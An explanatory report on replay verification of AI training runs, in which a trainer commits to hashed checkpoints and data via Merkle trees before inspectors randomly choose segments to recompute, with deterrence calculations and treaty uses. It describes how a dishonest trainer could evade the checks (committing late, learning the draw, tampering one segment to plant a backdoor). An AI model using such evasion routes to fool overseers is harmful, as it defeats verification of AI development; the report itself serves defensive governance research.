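# Committing to training checkpoints before inspectors choose which segments to replay

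## Why must the training record be fixed before the segments are chosen?

An AI developer can declare which data, settings and amount of computation it used to train a model, but outsiders have little to check the declaration against. The finished model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can work out its training history from them. In replay checking, one proposed solution, the developer keeps a record during training, and an outside party later repeats a few short stretches of the computation and compares the results with the record. The method depends on the developer fixing the record, in a way that rules out later changes, before anyone chooses which stretches to repeat.

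The trainer is the party that trains the model and must show that the run went as declared. The inspector is the party that checks the declaration. Many research papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier". The trainer may be a company that answers to a regulator, a state that has signed a treaty, or a contractor paid to do the computing.

### Training as a chain of updates

Training begins with random values for the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The computer then improves them in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples from the training data, measures the model's error on that batch, works out in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error (the gradient), and moves every weight a little that way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one such update as

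W_i = W_{i−1} − η · g_{i−1}

where W_i stands for all the weights after step i, g_{i−1} for the gradient at the previous weights, averaged over the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Large runs mostly use a more elaborate rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, known as the optimizer state.

Everything on the right-hand side exists before the step begins. Someone who has the state of the run at step 5,000 and the batches and settings for the next 500 steps can therefore compute the state at step 5,500 without knowing anything about the first 5,000 steps.

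Developers already save checkpoints at intervals during a training run. A checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state and anything else needed to continue training from that point. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. The training log is the trainer's declared, ordered record of checkpoints, data batches, settings and random seeds. To replay a segment, the inspector loads its starting checkpoint, runs the declared updates on the declared batches, and checks whether the result matches the declared ending checkpoint. A segment counts as fabricated if its declared start, data and settings do not lead to its declared end.

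Replaying the whole log would be impractical for an inspector. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government would have to spend as much on computing for its audits as all AI developers combined. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adds that trainers would be unlikely to agree to reveal all their data and weights, and that a full repeat would not reproduce the original. Small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic make two repetitions of the same updates diverge.

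Drift has little time to build up over one short segment, so the inspector can compare the recomputed end state with the declared one and allow a tolerance. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides the distance between these two states by the distance the weights travelled during the recomputed segment. An honest segment scores close to zero. If the trainer did no work and submitted the starting weights as the end weights, the score is exactly 1.

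### Commit, choose, open, replay

Replaying a sample takes four moves, and their order matters as much as their content.

1. Commit. The trainer computes a hash of its training log and publishes it or hands it to the inspector. A hash is a short fingerprint of data for which finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so the published value ties the trainer to one log while the log itself stays private. In practice the trainer arranges the hashes of many checkpoints in a Merkle tree, whose single top value covers them all. The commitment has to cover the data as well as the weights. Jia and colleagues require a signature of the training data for this reason: a trainer that had fixed only its weights could afterwards try to construct data that made them look right.

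2. Choose. With the commitment in hand, the inspector draws the segments for replay at random. The set it draws is the challenge. The random numbers must come from a source that the trainer could neither predict nor influence when it committed, for instance a public randomness beacon. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the next block on a public ledger, a value that does not yet exist at the moment of commitment.

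3. Open. The trainer hands over the drawn segments: for each one the starting checkpoint, the batches and the end weights, with the few hashes that prove they belong to the committed log. If the fingerprints do not fit, the inspector rejects the run without replaying anything. Where even these pieces are too sensitive to hand over, Shavit proposes that the trainer supply them inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside, so that only the verdict leaves the room.

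4. Replay. The inspector runs the drawn segments and compares. A single segment outside the tolerance is enough to reject the run.

Designs that otherwise differ a good deal use the same order. In *OVIG* (2026), a provider trains a model on a published task, then posts one Merkle root for the final model and another for the states saved during training, before intervals are sampled. The stated purpose is to stop the provider from swapping the end states once it has seen the sample. *Training Witnesses* (2026) applies the idea to single updates. The system records short numerical summaries of the weights, the optimizer state and the data before an update, then summaries of the declared result, and only then uses a random number to decide whether to challenge that update.

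### A trainer that cheats only when it expects to get away with it

A sample leaves most of the run unchecked, so some cheating will go undetected. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of trainer being inspected. Cryptographers have traditionally modeled a dishonest party either as one that follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, or as one that may do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe a party in between, which is willing to cheat actively, but only if it isn't caught. They believe this fits many business, political and diplomatic settings, where institutions cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure.

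Under their definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε (0 < ε ≤ 1) if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. An attempt may still succeed, but the designer can adjust how likely cheaters are to be caught.

Shavit adopts this covert adversary as the model of a trainer in two settings. Within a country, regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties on companies that break the rules. Between countries, the precedent is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Refusing to open a drawn segment does not help the trainer in either setting, because inspectors can treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

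Sampling deters violations only if the government fears exposure. A government that has already decided to leave a treaty has little to fear from exposure, so no sampling rate will deter it. Sampling can still detect the violation, which has some value.

### An example with 200 segments

Suppose a run takes 100,000 updates and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 500, which gives 200 segments. The trainer never computed 20 of them and filled the gap in the log with invented checkpoints, perhaps to save money or to hide time spent training on undeclared data. The trainer commits to this log. The inspector then draws 10 segments at random and replays them, which takes a twentieth of the original computation.

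The trainer passes only if all ten draws land on the 180 honest segments. The first draw has a 180/200 chance of landing on one. If it does, 179 honest segments remain among 199, so the chance for the second draw is 179/199, and so on down to 171/191 for the tenth. The trainer's chance of passing is the product of these ten fractions, about 0.34.

A simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. If s is the share of segments that the trainer fabricated and k the number that the inspector draws, the chance of passing is at most

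(1 − s)^k

Here that is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The exact figure is slightly lower because the inspector never draws the same segment twice. The formula does not depend on the total number of segments, so a run ten times as long, with the same share fabricated, requires no more draws. If segments stay the same length, the inspector therefore replays a smaller share of a longer run.

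| Share fabricated | 10 drawn | 29 drawn | 50 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 75% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 23% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

*Upper bound on the trainer's chance of passing.*

The column for 29 draws comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who calculated how many segments an inspector needs to replay to catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated. For the run of 200 segments, the exact calculation gives 27.

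For a covert adversary, the original ten draws may already be enough. If the trainer gains G by passing and loses L when the inspector exposes it, cheating has an expected value of 0.34 G − 0.66 L, which is negative once L exceeds about half of G. The loss from fines, revoked licences or a collapsed treaty could easily exceed that.

In the top row of the table, where the trainer fabricated one segment out of 200, ten draws catch it only one time in twenty. Nguyen and colleagues describe someone who tampers with one segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In their test runs, the chance of drawing that segment was between 1.5% and 12%. Choi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that an inspector who replays only a little is nearly certain to miss a log that is false in a few data points, and they aim instead to catch logs that are false in a substantial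 part.

The formula holds if a fabricated segment always fails when the inspector replays it and the draw is independent of where the fabricated segments lie. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on small models of up to about 500,000 weights. With ten draws, 31% to 49% of runs passed when a tenth of the segments were fabricated, 2% to 4% passed when three tenths were, and none passed when half were. Chance explains nearly all of the gap between the 49% figure and the formula's prediction, because in 21 of the 22 passing runs behind that figure, no draw had landed on a fabricated segment. The experimenters drew the segments at the start of each run, before any commitment. This did not distort the results because their simulated cheats ignored the draw, but a real trainer would take it into account when choosing which segments to fabricate.

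Suppose the trainer in the example learns in advance which ten segments the inspectors will replay. It can put its 20 invented segments among the other 190 and be certain to pass. It could also invent more than 20 and still pass.

Suppose a run has 200 segments, and the inspector keeps the choice of ten to replay secret until the run is over, but the trainer may still write its log afterwards. The trainer can wait for the ten numbers, compute only those segments and invent the other 190. The inspector will replay the ten and find them all correct, even though the other 95% of the run never took place. Drawing more segments would make the trainer compute slightly more but would not expose the deception.

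The inspector does the same work and sees the same kind of evidence in all three versions of the example. They differ only in whether the trainer had fixed the log and, if so, what it knew at that point. The rest of this report covers how to keep the trainer from learning the draw too early or writing the log too late.

### From ownership disputes to treaties

Jia and colleagues devised checkpoint replay for two other situations. In one, several parties claim to own the same model, and the true owner wants to prove that it did the training. In the other, someone farms out training to workers it does not trust and wants to know that they returned honest results. The owner encrypts its log, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which keeps a thief from claiming to have published first. Jia and colleagues noted that replaying enough randomly chosen segments would give confidence, but their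 procedure re-runs the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. A trainer can identify those segments from its own log. Later researchers showed that forged logs could pass the original check with less work than honest training takes.

Shavit applied the idea to rules on large training runs, where the suspect is different. A thief in an ownership dispute has the finished model and must invent a history for it, whereas a trainer that has broken a rule knows the true history and may be willing to hide it even if that costs more than the original run. A timestamp that shows who came first is of little use against such a trainer. Shavit argues that it helps the inspector if the trainer must commit to its log without knowing which checks will follow. Under the same plan, chips would save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and inspectors could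 compare the log with those hashes.

Proposals for international agreements on AI have since included replay. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that data centre operators keep registries of what their chips did, and that a mutually trusted data centre re-run parts of them. This is meant to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. They consider the need for access to code a major drawback, because that code may be among states' best-kept secrets in the situations where they would need such checks.

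Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One layer uses replay to check declared work, alongside power meters and other sensors meant to detect undeclared work. They consider replay incomplete without further constraints on what a valid log may look like, and leave open which constraints would be sufficient.

In 2026 the method was still one option among many. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that three included re-running declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the approaches of Jia and colleagues and of Shavit among mechanisms for verifying a treaty, and rates their feasibility as "requires R&D".

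## How do hashes and Merkle trees fix checkpoints and data?

Hashing lets a trainer commit to a very large set of checkpoints with only 32 bytes. A model with 10 billion weights, for example, takes up 40 GB at 4 bytes per weight. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, which adds another 80 GB. A trainer that saves all of this at the start of a run and after each of 1,024 segments ends up with about 123 TB of checkpoints.

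### What the hash function has to guarantee

SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) output from an input of any length, from a single learning rate to a 120 GB checkpoint. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one bit of the input gives an output that looks unrelated. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, because there are far more possible inputs than outputs, but the scheme depends on nobody being able to find them.

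Cryptographers define a weaker and a stronger version of this requirement. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find, for a given input, another input with the same hash. It has collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions are easier to find because the searcher chooses both inputs, so each new hash may match any earlier one. For SHA-256, trying inputs at random would take about 2^256 attempts to find a second preimage and about 2^128 to find a collision, both far more than anyone could carry out.

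A replay scheme needs collision resistance because the trainer writes the data it commits to. A trainer that could find collisions might prepare two versions of a checkpoint with the same hash and decide later which one to reveal. Once the trainer has published a hash, though, it would need a second preimage to change the data behind it. So if researchers learn in 2030 how to find collisions for a function that a trainer used in 2026, the old commitment still holds unless the trainer already knew the method in 2026.

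A commitment should be binding, meaning the trainer cannot open it to two different contents, and hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about the contents before the trainer opens it. Collision resistance makes a hash binding, but hiding requires the random salts described below.

### From the leaves to the root, and back to one leaf

Take the Merkle tree for a run with only four segments, A, B, C and D. The trainer first hashes the record of each segment, which gives the four leaves of the tree. It then joins the hashes of A and B end to end and hashes the result, and does the same with C and D. Finally it joins those two hashes and hashes them again. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining end to end:

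h_AB = H(H(A) ‖ H(B))

h_CD = H(H(C) ‖ H(D))

root = H(h_AB ‖ h_CD)

The trainer publishes the root. To open segment C, the trainer gives the inspector the record of C and two hashes, H(D) and h_AB. The inspector hashes the record, joins the result with H(D) and hashes the pair, then joins that hash with h_AB and hashes again. If the final hash equals the published root, C belongs to the committed record.

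If the trainer hands over a different record in place of C, the inspector's calculation starts from a different input and must still end at the same root to pass. That requires a collision somewhere on the way up the tree, meaning two different inputs that produce the same hash. The tree is therefore as binding as the hash function.

With 1,024 segments, the number of hashes halves at each level of the tree and reaches one after ten steps. An opening contains the segment's own record plus one neighbouring hash per step, which comes to ten hashes, or 320 bytes. A challenge of ten segments therefore requires at most 3,200 bytes of hashes.

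An opening also proves the position of a segment. If the segments are numbered from 0 to 1,023 and the inspector asks for number 700, its hash pairs with that of 701. Their parent is number 350 in the next row, which pairs with 351, and the parent of those two is number 175, which pairs with 174. Even numbers go on the left and odd numbers on the right, so the segment number determines how the inspector joins the hashes at all ten steps. The trainer therefore cannot answer a request for segment 700 with an honestly trained segment from elsewhere in the run. *OVIG* also places the position number in front of the data before hashing each leaf. A careful implementation puts different markers in front of leaves and inner nodes, so that nobody can pass off the 64 bytes hashed to form an inner node as a leaf.

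For 1,024 segments, the trainer could publish a plain list of hashes instead of a tree, since the list would take only 32 KB. Trees become worthwhile with longer lists. The hashes of a billion training documents would fill about 32 GB, whereas an opening in a tree of that size takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### What a leaf must contain

To replay a segment, the inspector needs everything that influences its updates, so the commitment must cover all of it. If a value is left out and the inspector has to guess it, an honest segment may fail. If the trainer instead supplies it after seeing the challenge, the trainer can pick a value that makes a false segment pass.

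Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, listed the necessary contents a year before Jia and colleagues published their replay scheme. Berghoff worked at Germany's federal office for information security and was concerned with poisoning, in which an attacker slips manipulated examples into the training data. With later additions, the list comes to this:

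- Weights at the start and end of the segment. The inspector has nothing to run without the starting weights, and nothing to compare the result with if the end weights are missing.
- Optimizer state. An inspector who restarts Adam with empty running averages takes different steps from the first update onwards.
- Random-number state. Many runs switch off random parts of the network during training or randomly flip and crop images. The inspector has to reproduce the same random choices. Nguyen and colleagues, who train one of their models on randomly flipped and cropped images, save the state of this process in every checkpoint. Berghoff would let the trainer omit the random-number state where the inspector can work it out from the original seed and the step number.
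- Hashes of the batches, in order. The same examples in a different order lead to a different result. A list of example numbers is enough only if another part of the commitment ties each number to its content. Otherwise the trainer could replace the text behind example 4,127 after the fact.
- Learning rate and other settings. The learning rate usually changes in the course of a run. The commitment has to fix its value for each update, along with the batch size, the error measure and any limits on the size of gradients.
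- Code version. Two versions of the same library may split text into units differently or add numbers in a different order. Berghoff's list includes the optimizer and the error measure but no software version. Choi and colleagues allow for details of the software and hardware in theirs.

Settings and code that stay the same throughout the run need only one leaf of their own, which the trainer opens once. Each segment also needs its first and last step number. Berghoff warns that the declared number of steps is unverified until someone replays the segment, since a trainer could have taken many more.

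### From numbers to bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and the same checkpoint can be written as bytes in many ways. A program may store the layers in a different order, use 2 bytes per number instead of 4, or write the bytes of each number in reverse. Any of these changes the hash completely. The trainer and inspector must therefore agree before the run begins on one fixed way of writing out the record, called a canonical serialization. Berghoff puts the order of the weights and the structure of all other entries into the tree, and calls for a standard list so that different parties can use the same format.

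A careless format can also give two different records the same hash. If the trainer writes out the example numbers in a batch without separators, a batch with examples 12 and 3 and a batch with examples 1 and 23 both become "123". The trainer could then commit to one batch and open the other without breaking the hash function. Writing every number with the same number of digits, or putting each entry's length in front of it, prevents this.

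Mistakes of this kind also occur in published cryptography. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search for flaws in cryptographic constructions and found eight that lacked properties their designers had claimed. One recurring cause was variable-length entries with no marked boundaries between them. Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, advises developers who need to hash several inputs together to use a method built for the purpose, such as SequenceHash.

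In a large run, no single chip holds the whole checkpoint. If the 120 GB from the example above is split across 1,000 chips, each can hash its own 120 MB, and the 1,000 hashes form a small tree whose root goes into the leaf. Nobody has to collect the checkpoint in one place. The boundaries between the pieces should follow the structure of the model, for instance a fixed number of megabytes per layer. If they followed the arrangement of the trainer's chips, an inspector with 64 chips would have to reconstruct that arrangement before computing any matching hashes.

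The number of branches at each node can vary with the tree's use. Berghoff recommends joining hashes in pairs at the level of checkpoints, because the inspector opens only a few of them and pairs keep openings short. Inside a checkpoint, the inspector checks all the weights together, so larger groups save space. A tree with four branches at each node has a third as many inner nodes as one with two, but for 1,024 leaves its openings would contain 15 hashes instead of 10.

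Berghoff estimates the storage for a network of 2^27 weights (about 134 million), using a Merkle tree with 16 branches at each node. The weights take 512 MB and the inner hashes take less than another 512 MB, so each checkpoint needs at most 1 GB. Including the optimizer state doubles this bound to 2 GB. That is right for optimizers with one running average per weight, but Adam has two and would need up to 3 GB. Berghoff's tree goes down to individual weights, so most of the space for inner hashes is avoidable. If the trainer hashed the weights in 1 MB blocks, 512 hashes would be enough, taking up 16 KB.

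### A separate tree for the data

The training data can have their own Merkle tree. The data usually exist before the run begins, so the trainer can commit to them before committing to any checkpoint. A separate tree also avoids hashing the data again on each pass, since a run may go through them several times. Each segment's leaf then only has to list which examples the segment used, and the inspector looks up their hashes in the data tree.

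Choi and colleagues go further and make the run itself depend on the hashes of the data. They calculate the random seed s as

s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_a) ‖ r)

where d_1 to d_a are the training examples and r is a number that the trainer chooses, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the examples. A trainer that changes one bit of one example afterwards gets an entirely different order, which no longer fits its checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree for this calculation as well, so that the trainer has to reveal only the examples an inspector needs.

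### Two layouts, six years apart

The 2020 proposal and *OVIG*, from June 2026, both save one entry per checkpoint and let the inspector open a few entries at a time, but they divide the rest of the information differently.

| | Berghoff | *OVIG* |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | One signed root over everything | Separate roots for starting model, data, saved states and final model |
| Entry for a saved state | Step number, weights, optimizer values, random-number state if needed, examples used in the next segment | Position, step number, trainable weights, optimizer state |
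| Order of examples | Listed entry by entry | Follows from rules published before training |
| Settings | In the tree | Published in full before training |
| Result of a replay | Must match exactly | Must lie within a measured tolerance |

*OVIG*'s entries can be shorter because, in its setting, a customer orders the training and publishes the starting model, data, seeds and settings before the provider begins. A company that a regulator inspects usually has no such customer. It chooses its own data and settings, so its commitment has to cover them, and Berghoff's longer list fits that case better.

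The last row of the table means that the trainer has to hand over the actual end weights of a segment. If repeating the same updates gave exactly the same weights, as Berghoff assumes, the inspector could hash its own result and compare it with the committed hash. But real hardware causes drift, so the two hashes can differ even for an honest segment. The inspector therefore uses the committed hash only to confirm that the weights it receives are the ones the trainer committed to.

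### Linking the segments to each other and to the model

Even if all 1,024 segments in a tree pass replay, they may not describe the training of the delivered model. They could come from different runs, or from a single run that produced another model. Choi and colleagues describe a trainer that joins the records of two runs, so that the data used early in the second run never appear in the declaration. The commitment rules out these cases only if each segment ends in exactly the state where the next one starts, and the last segment ends in the delivered model.

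One way to ensure this is to store each state only once. *OVIG* uses a single ordered list of states, in which segment i runs from state i to state i + 1. Neighbouring segments share the state at their boundary, so there cannot be two conflicting versions of it. For 1,024 segments, the list has 1,025 states. Before anyone draws segments, the protocol also checks that the first state matches the published starting model and the last state matches the final model. Where the provider trains only a small part of the weights, the rest must be unchanged in the final model.

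Berghoff's tree also stores each checkpoint once, and its last checkpoint is meant to be the finished model. But the checks listed for a partial replay compare that checkpoint with the delivered model only if the inspector draws the last segment. An inspector using this layout should always make that comparison, which takes one opening and almost no extra work.

SciCheck, from November 2026, stores a start and an end for each segment. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not require the segments to form one continuous run ending at the submitted model. A scientist could therefore commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. They point out that the committed hashes would be enough to check continuity, but leave that check to a full implementation.

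For the run of 1,024 segments, such a check would compare 1,023 pairs of hashes, plus one more pair for the final model. The trainer would have to reveal two hashes per segment, 64 KB in total, but no weights. SciCheck creates a new Merkle tree for every pass through the data, 25 of them in each test run, so the comparison has to continue from the end of one tree to the start of the next. The comparison should also cover the optimizer state, because the trainer could otherwise change it between two segments. SciCheck's record of a segment includes the optimizer state at the start but only the weights at the end.

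A trainer that declares random starting weights should also have to show that the declared seed produces them. Otherwise it could begin the record with a model it had already trained on undeclared data, and every later segment would still pass when replayed.

A trainer can still join two runs in a linked record, but it must then declare the jump between them as a segment, and that segment fails when the inspector replays it. Although a random draw of 10 out of 1,024 segments would include it only about 1% of the time, the weights usually change much more across such a jump than in ordinary training. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, Choi and colleagues switched from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint, and the size of the weight change revealed the switch. An inspector can replay any segment with an unusually large weight change in addition to the random ones.

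### Salts for data that others could guess

A hash conceals its input only from someone who cannot guess it. An outsider who suspects a trainer used a certain book can put the book in the agreed format, hash it, and look for the result among the hashes the trainer revealed. To find a learning rate, a program could hash every plausible value in a fraction of a second.

Berghoff writes that the inner hashes of the tree leak no information about the training data. Because the proposal contains no salts, this holds only for data nobody can guess, such as private medical images. Much of the training data for language models is public web pages, books and code, which an inspector could guess. In Berghoff's procedure, the inspector receives the hash of every training example, even if it replays only a few segments, so it could test its guesses against the entire data set. Each opening also discloses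 the hash of a neighbouring leaf, which is the first of the opening's ten hashes.

A salt prevents such guessing. The trainer generates a random value of, say, 32 bytes for each leaf and hashes it together with the data:

leaf = H(salt ‖ data)

Someone who guesses the data correctly still has to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. When the trainer opens a leaf, it reveals the salt along with the data, and the inspector hashes both. The commitment stays binding because opening the leaf with a different salt or different data would again require finding a collision.

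Each leaf needs its own salt. If all the leaves shared one, the first opening would reveal it and expose the other leaves to guessing. The trainer can compute each salt from one secret key and the leaf's number, so it doesn't have to store a billion random values. When it opens a leaf, it reveals that leaf's salt but not the key. Examples inside a batch also need separate salts if the inspector is to see only some of them.

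With unsalted hashes, the inspector could check the whole data set for exact copies of forbidden files without seeing any of the data. Salting prevents this unless the trainer cooperates. The loss is limited, because changing a single character of a forbidden file would defeat the check anyway. *OVIG* does not need salts, since its data are public and it does not aim to keep anything private in a dispute.

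### The choice of hash function in late 2026

SHA-256 belongs to the SHA-2 family. SHA-3, a later standard, has a different internal design, so an attack on one would probably not work on the other. Either is suitable for a replay scheme. A third group of hash functions, of which Poseidon is the best known, reduces the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs, which let a trainer prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. Ordinary hash functions shuffle individual bits, which takes a lot of computation to express in a proof, whereas Poseidon adds and multiplies large numbers. Poseidon and similar functions are newer, and cryptographers have spent far less time trying to break them. An inspector who receives the checkpoint and hashes it directly has no reason to accept that risk.

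In October 2026 Valsorda rated SHA-2 "still fine". Valsorda also expects quantum computers to pose no practical threat to symmetric cryptography, which includes hash functions.

AI systems have meanwhile become capable of finding new attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 191 tasks, some of them on hash functions, and concludes that language models are increasingly able to do cryptanalysis. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that considerably weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use. AES is more similar to a hash function than HAWK is, because AES and hash functions both repeat a simple scrambling step many times. The attack works on 7 of these rounds, while the full cipher has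 10. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) suggests that the model's not finding a stronger attack may matter more than the attack it found.

More serious news followed in December. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). The companies have not named the algorithms. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, understands that the advance concerns at least one widely used public-key system. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's warning that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) quotes the warning's examples of algorithms for operators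 to look for, all of which are public-key methods rather than hash functions.

For a replay scheme, this news affects the signature on the root more than the tree beneath it. Berghoff insists on a digital signature so that everyone can tell which root came from the trainer. Many systems use elliptic curves for these signatures. If elliptic-curve signatures could be forged, an outsider could issue a false root in the trainer's name, and a trainer whose run had failed inspection could claim that its root was forged. The usual replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers. In November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, but CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already impractical.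 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, also remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

CIRG, a group of independent cryptographers, recommends building systems in which individual schemes can be replaced quickly. A trainer can do this by naming the hash function in the commitment and keeping the checkpoints, so that it can hash them again with another function if necessary. The new root has to be in place before the old function fails, because after that nothing would prove that the checkpoints are the original ones. For a treaty meant to last decades, the trainer could publish two roots from the start, one made with SHA-256 and one with SHA-3. A false opening would then have to match both roots, and the second adds only 32 bytes to the commitment.

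## What can a trainer change if it commits too late?

A hash commits a trainer to its record only once somebody else holds the hash. Until then, the trainer can change the record and hash it again without anyone noticing. How much the trainer can change depends on when it hands over the hash and what it knows by then.

If the earlier run of 200 segments lasts 100 days, the trainer completes two segments a day. It could commit at four moments.

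| When the trainer commits | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Before training, to data and settings | Depart from the plan and invent checkpoints |
| Every day, to that day's checkpoints and batches | Rewrite the current day |
| On day 100, to everything at once | Compose the whole record, knowing the finished model |
| After the draw | Compute only the drawn segments |

Most designs combine several of these moments. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) sets out a full timetable for a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further on the customer's data. The two sides first publish the settings and a Merkle root of the data. During training, the provider adds a hash of every step to a chain in which each entry depends on the previous one. After the last step, it hands over a "seal" containing the end of the chain, a Merkle root over all steps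 and the hash of the final weights. The auditor checks the chain, acknowledges the seal and fixes a time. A public random value issued after that time determines which steps the auditor replays. The rule for turning this value into a list of steps is also recorded before training. The prototype is simpler. It uses locally generated random numbers and checks the hashes of batches without proving that the batches belong to the committed data set.

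### Fixing the plan before the first update

A trainer that commits before training starts has the least information to exploit. Shavit proposes that the trainer hash its settings and training batches before the run, and that the firmware of its AI chips (the built-in software that controls them) log the hash. The same firmware takes the random hashes of the weights described earlier, so the chip's log proves that the trainer committed to its plan before it produced the weights, without anyone having to trust the trainer's clock.

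A dishonest trainer needs a false plan that leads to the weights the chip recorded. When it commits, it has not yet computed those weights and does not know when the chip will record them. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, so a run on 1,000 chips would produce about 100 hashes a day. The chips must save hashes at random times because a trainer that knew the times could load other weights just beforehand.

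The logging firmware has to be on the chips from the beginning. A trainer could delay installing it until shortly before an inspection, so Shavit suggests that chips may have to confirm the update remotely before then. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of on-chip logging as medium and estimate that it is one to five years away. Without on-chip logging, the trainer can still send the inspector a hash of its plan before training. The hash proves when the plan existed, but not that the trainer hadn't already computed the weights.

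Nguyen and colleagues point out that scientists usually don't know the final architecture and settings until they have tried training, so a plan fixed at the outset would be either premature or too vague to check. They therefore let scientists experiment freely and post a complete "blueprint" for each run they want verified. If the verifier rejects the run, the blueprint stays on the ledger with the verdict, and the scientist posts a new one for the next attempt. This record is necessary because a trainer that could quietly withdraw its plans might register a hundred and later present the one that fits.

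Plans for a large run also change during training. For example, when the model's error suddenly jumps, engineers may go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that seem to have caused the problem. A protocol can allow this if the trainer commits to the amended plan before the first update it affects. An amendment committed later is no better than a plan written after the training it describes.

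### Why the batches need a commitment of their own

If the trainer has fixed its weights but not its data, only the gradient is still open in the basic update rule. Rearranged, the rule reads

g_{i−1} = (W_{i−1} − W_i) / η

The trainer can calculate which gradient would lead from one set of weights to the next and look for a batch that produces roughly that gradient. Researchers have shown that altered or reordered examples can steer an update in a chosen direction. A replay with such a batch could succeed even though the trainer used quite different data.

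Jia and colleagues guard against this with data signatures, one published hash for each batch. The trainer can withhold the data until the inspector asks for particular batches, which the inspector then checks against the hashes. They call this lazy verification and intend it for private data sets. The trainer must keep a complete copy of the data for as long as an inspection is possible.

Delayed disclosure protects less data than one might expect. If a run goes through its data E times, each time in a new random order, and the inspector replays a share r of every pass, Jia and colleagues calculate that the inspector sees on average this share of the examples:

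1 − (1 − r)^E

With r at 5%, the inspector sees 5% of the data after a single pass but 40% after ten.

Batch hashes keep the trainer from making up data after it has published its log, but not before. If the trainer doesn't commit to its data and weights until the end of the run, it can fit one to the other before committing to both. Choi and colleagues therefore want the trainer to choose its data before it knows the weights that the data will update. In their scheme, the data determine the order in which they are used, so someone choosing an example cannot tell what state the model will be in when it trains on that example. Choi and colleagues concede that this would not stop an example that steers the update in the same direction whatever the weights are, but they knew of no way to construct one.

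### One root a day or one at the end

A trainer that commits only on day 100 can rewrite earlier records using what it has learned since. Suppose a company learns on day 80 that the data it used on day 30 were forbidden. It can look for permitted data that lead to roughly the same checkpoints, or it can invent that day's two segments and hope the inspector chooses neither. Ten random draws out of 200 would miss both about 90% of the time. With daily roots, the inspector would already have held the hash of day 30 for 50 days, so the company would have had to falsify the record on day 30, before it knew the data were forbidden.

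Frequent roots also limit how much computation the trainer can put into a false record. Baker and colleagues note that an inspector who can account for all of the trainer's chips may be able to assume that a false record took no more computation than the declared run. If the root is due every evening, the trainer has only that day's spare capacity to produce a false record.

Daily roots total only 3.2 KB for the whole run. Each root should also cover the previous one, which fixes their order. Nguyen and colleagues also use their root for each pass through the data to save storage. Once they have drawn segments from a pass, the scientist can delete its other checkpoints. They measured a 5- to 17-fold reduction in checkpoint storage, but drawing segments while the run continues gives the trainer information about later draws. Nguyen and colleagues have not implemented the ledger itself.

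A chain of hashes on the trainer's own disk does not protect against rewriting, however often the trainer extends it, because the trainer can recompute the chain from any point onwards. In ReplayAudit, the auditor acknowledges the chain only after the last step, so the records are protected only from then on. *Training Witnesses* streams its records to a public website during training. It also signs each record with a new key that expires after one signature, to keep the trainer from signing a replacement for an old record. The signing scheme works only if the trainer cannot extract keys from a sealed program on its own computer, which the designers treat as an engineering assumption. An inspector that keeps its own copy of each root does not need that assumption.

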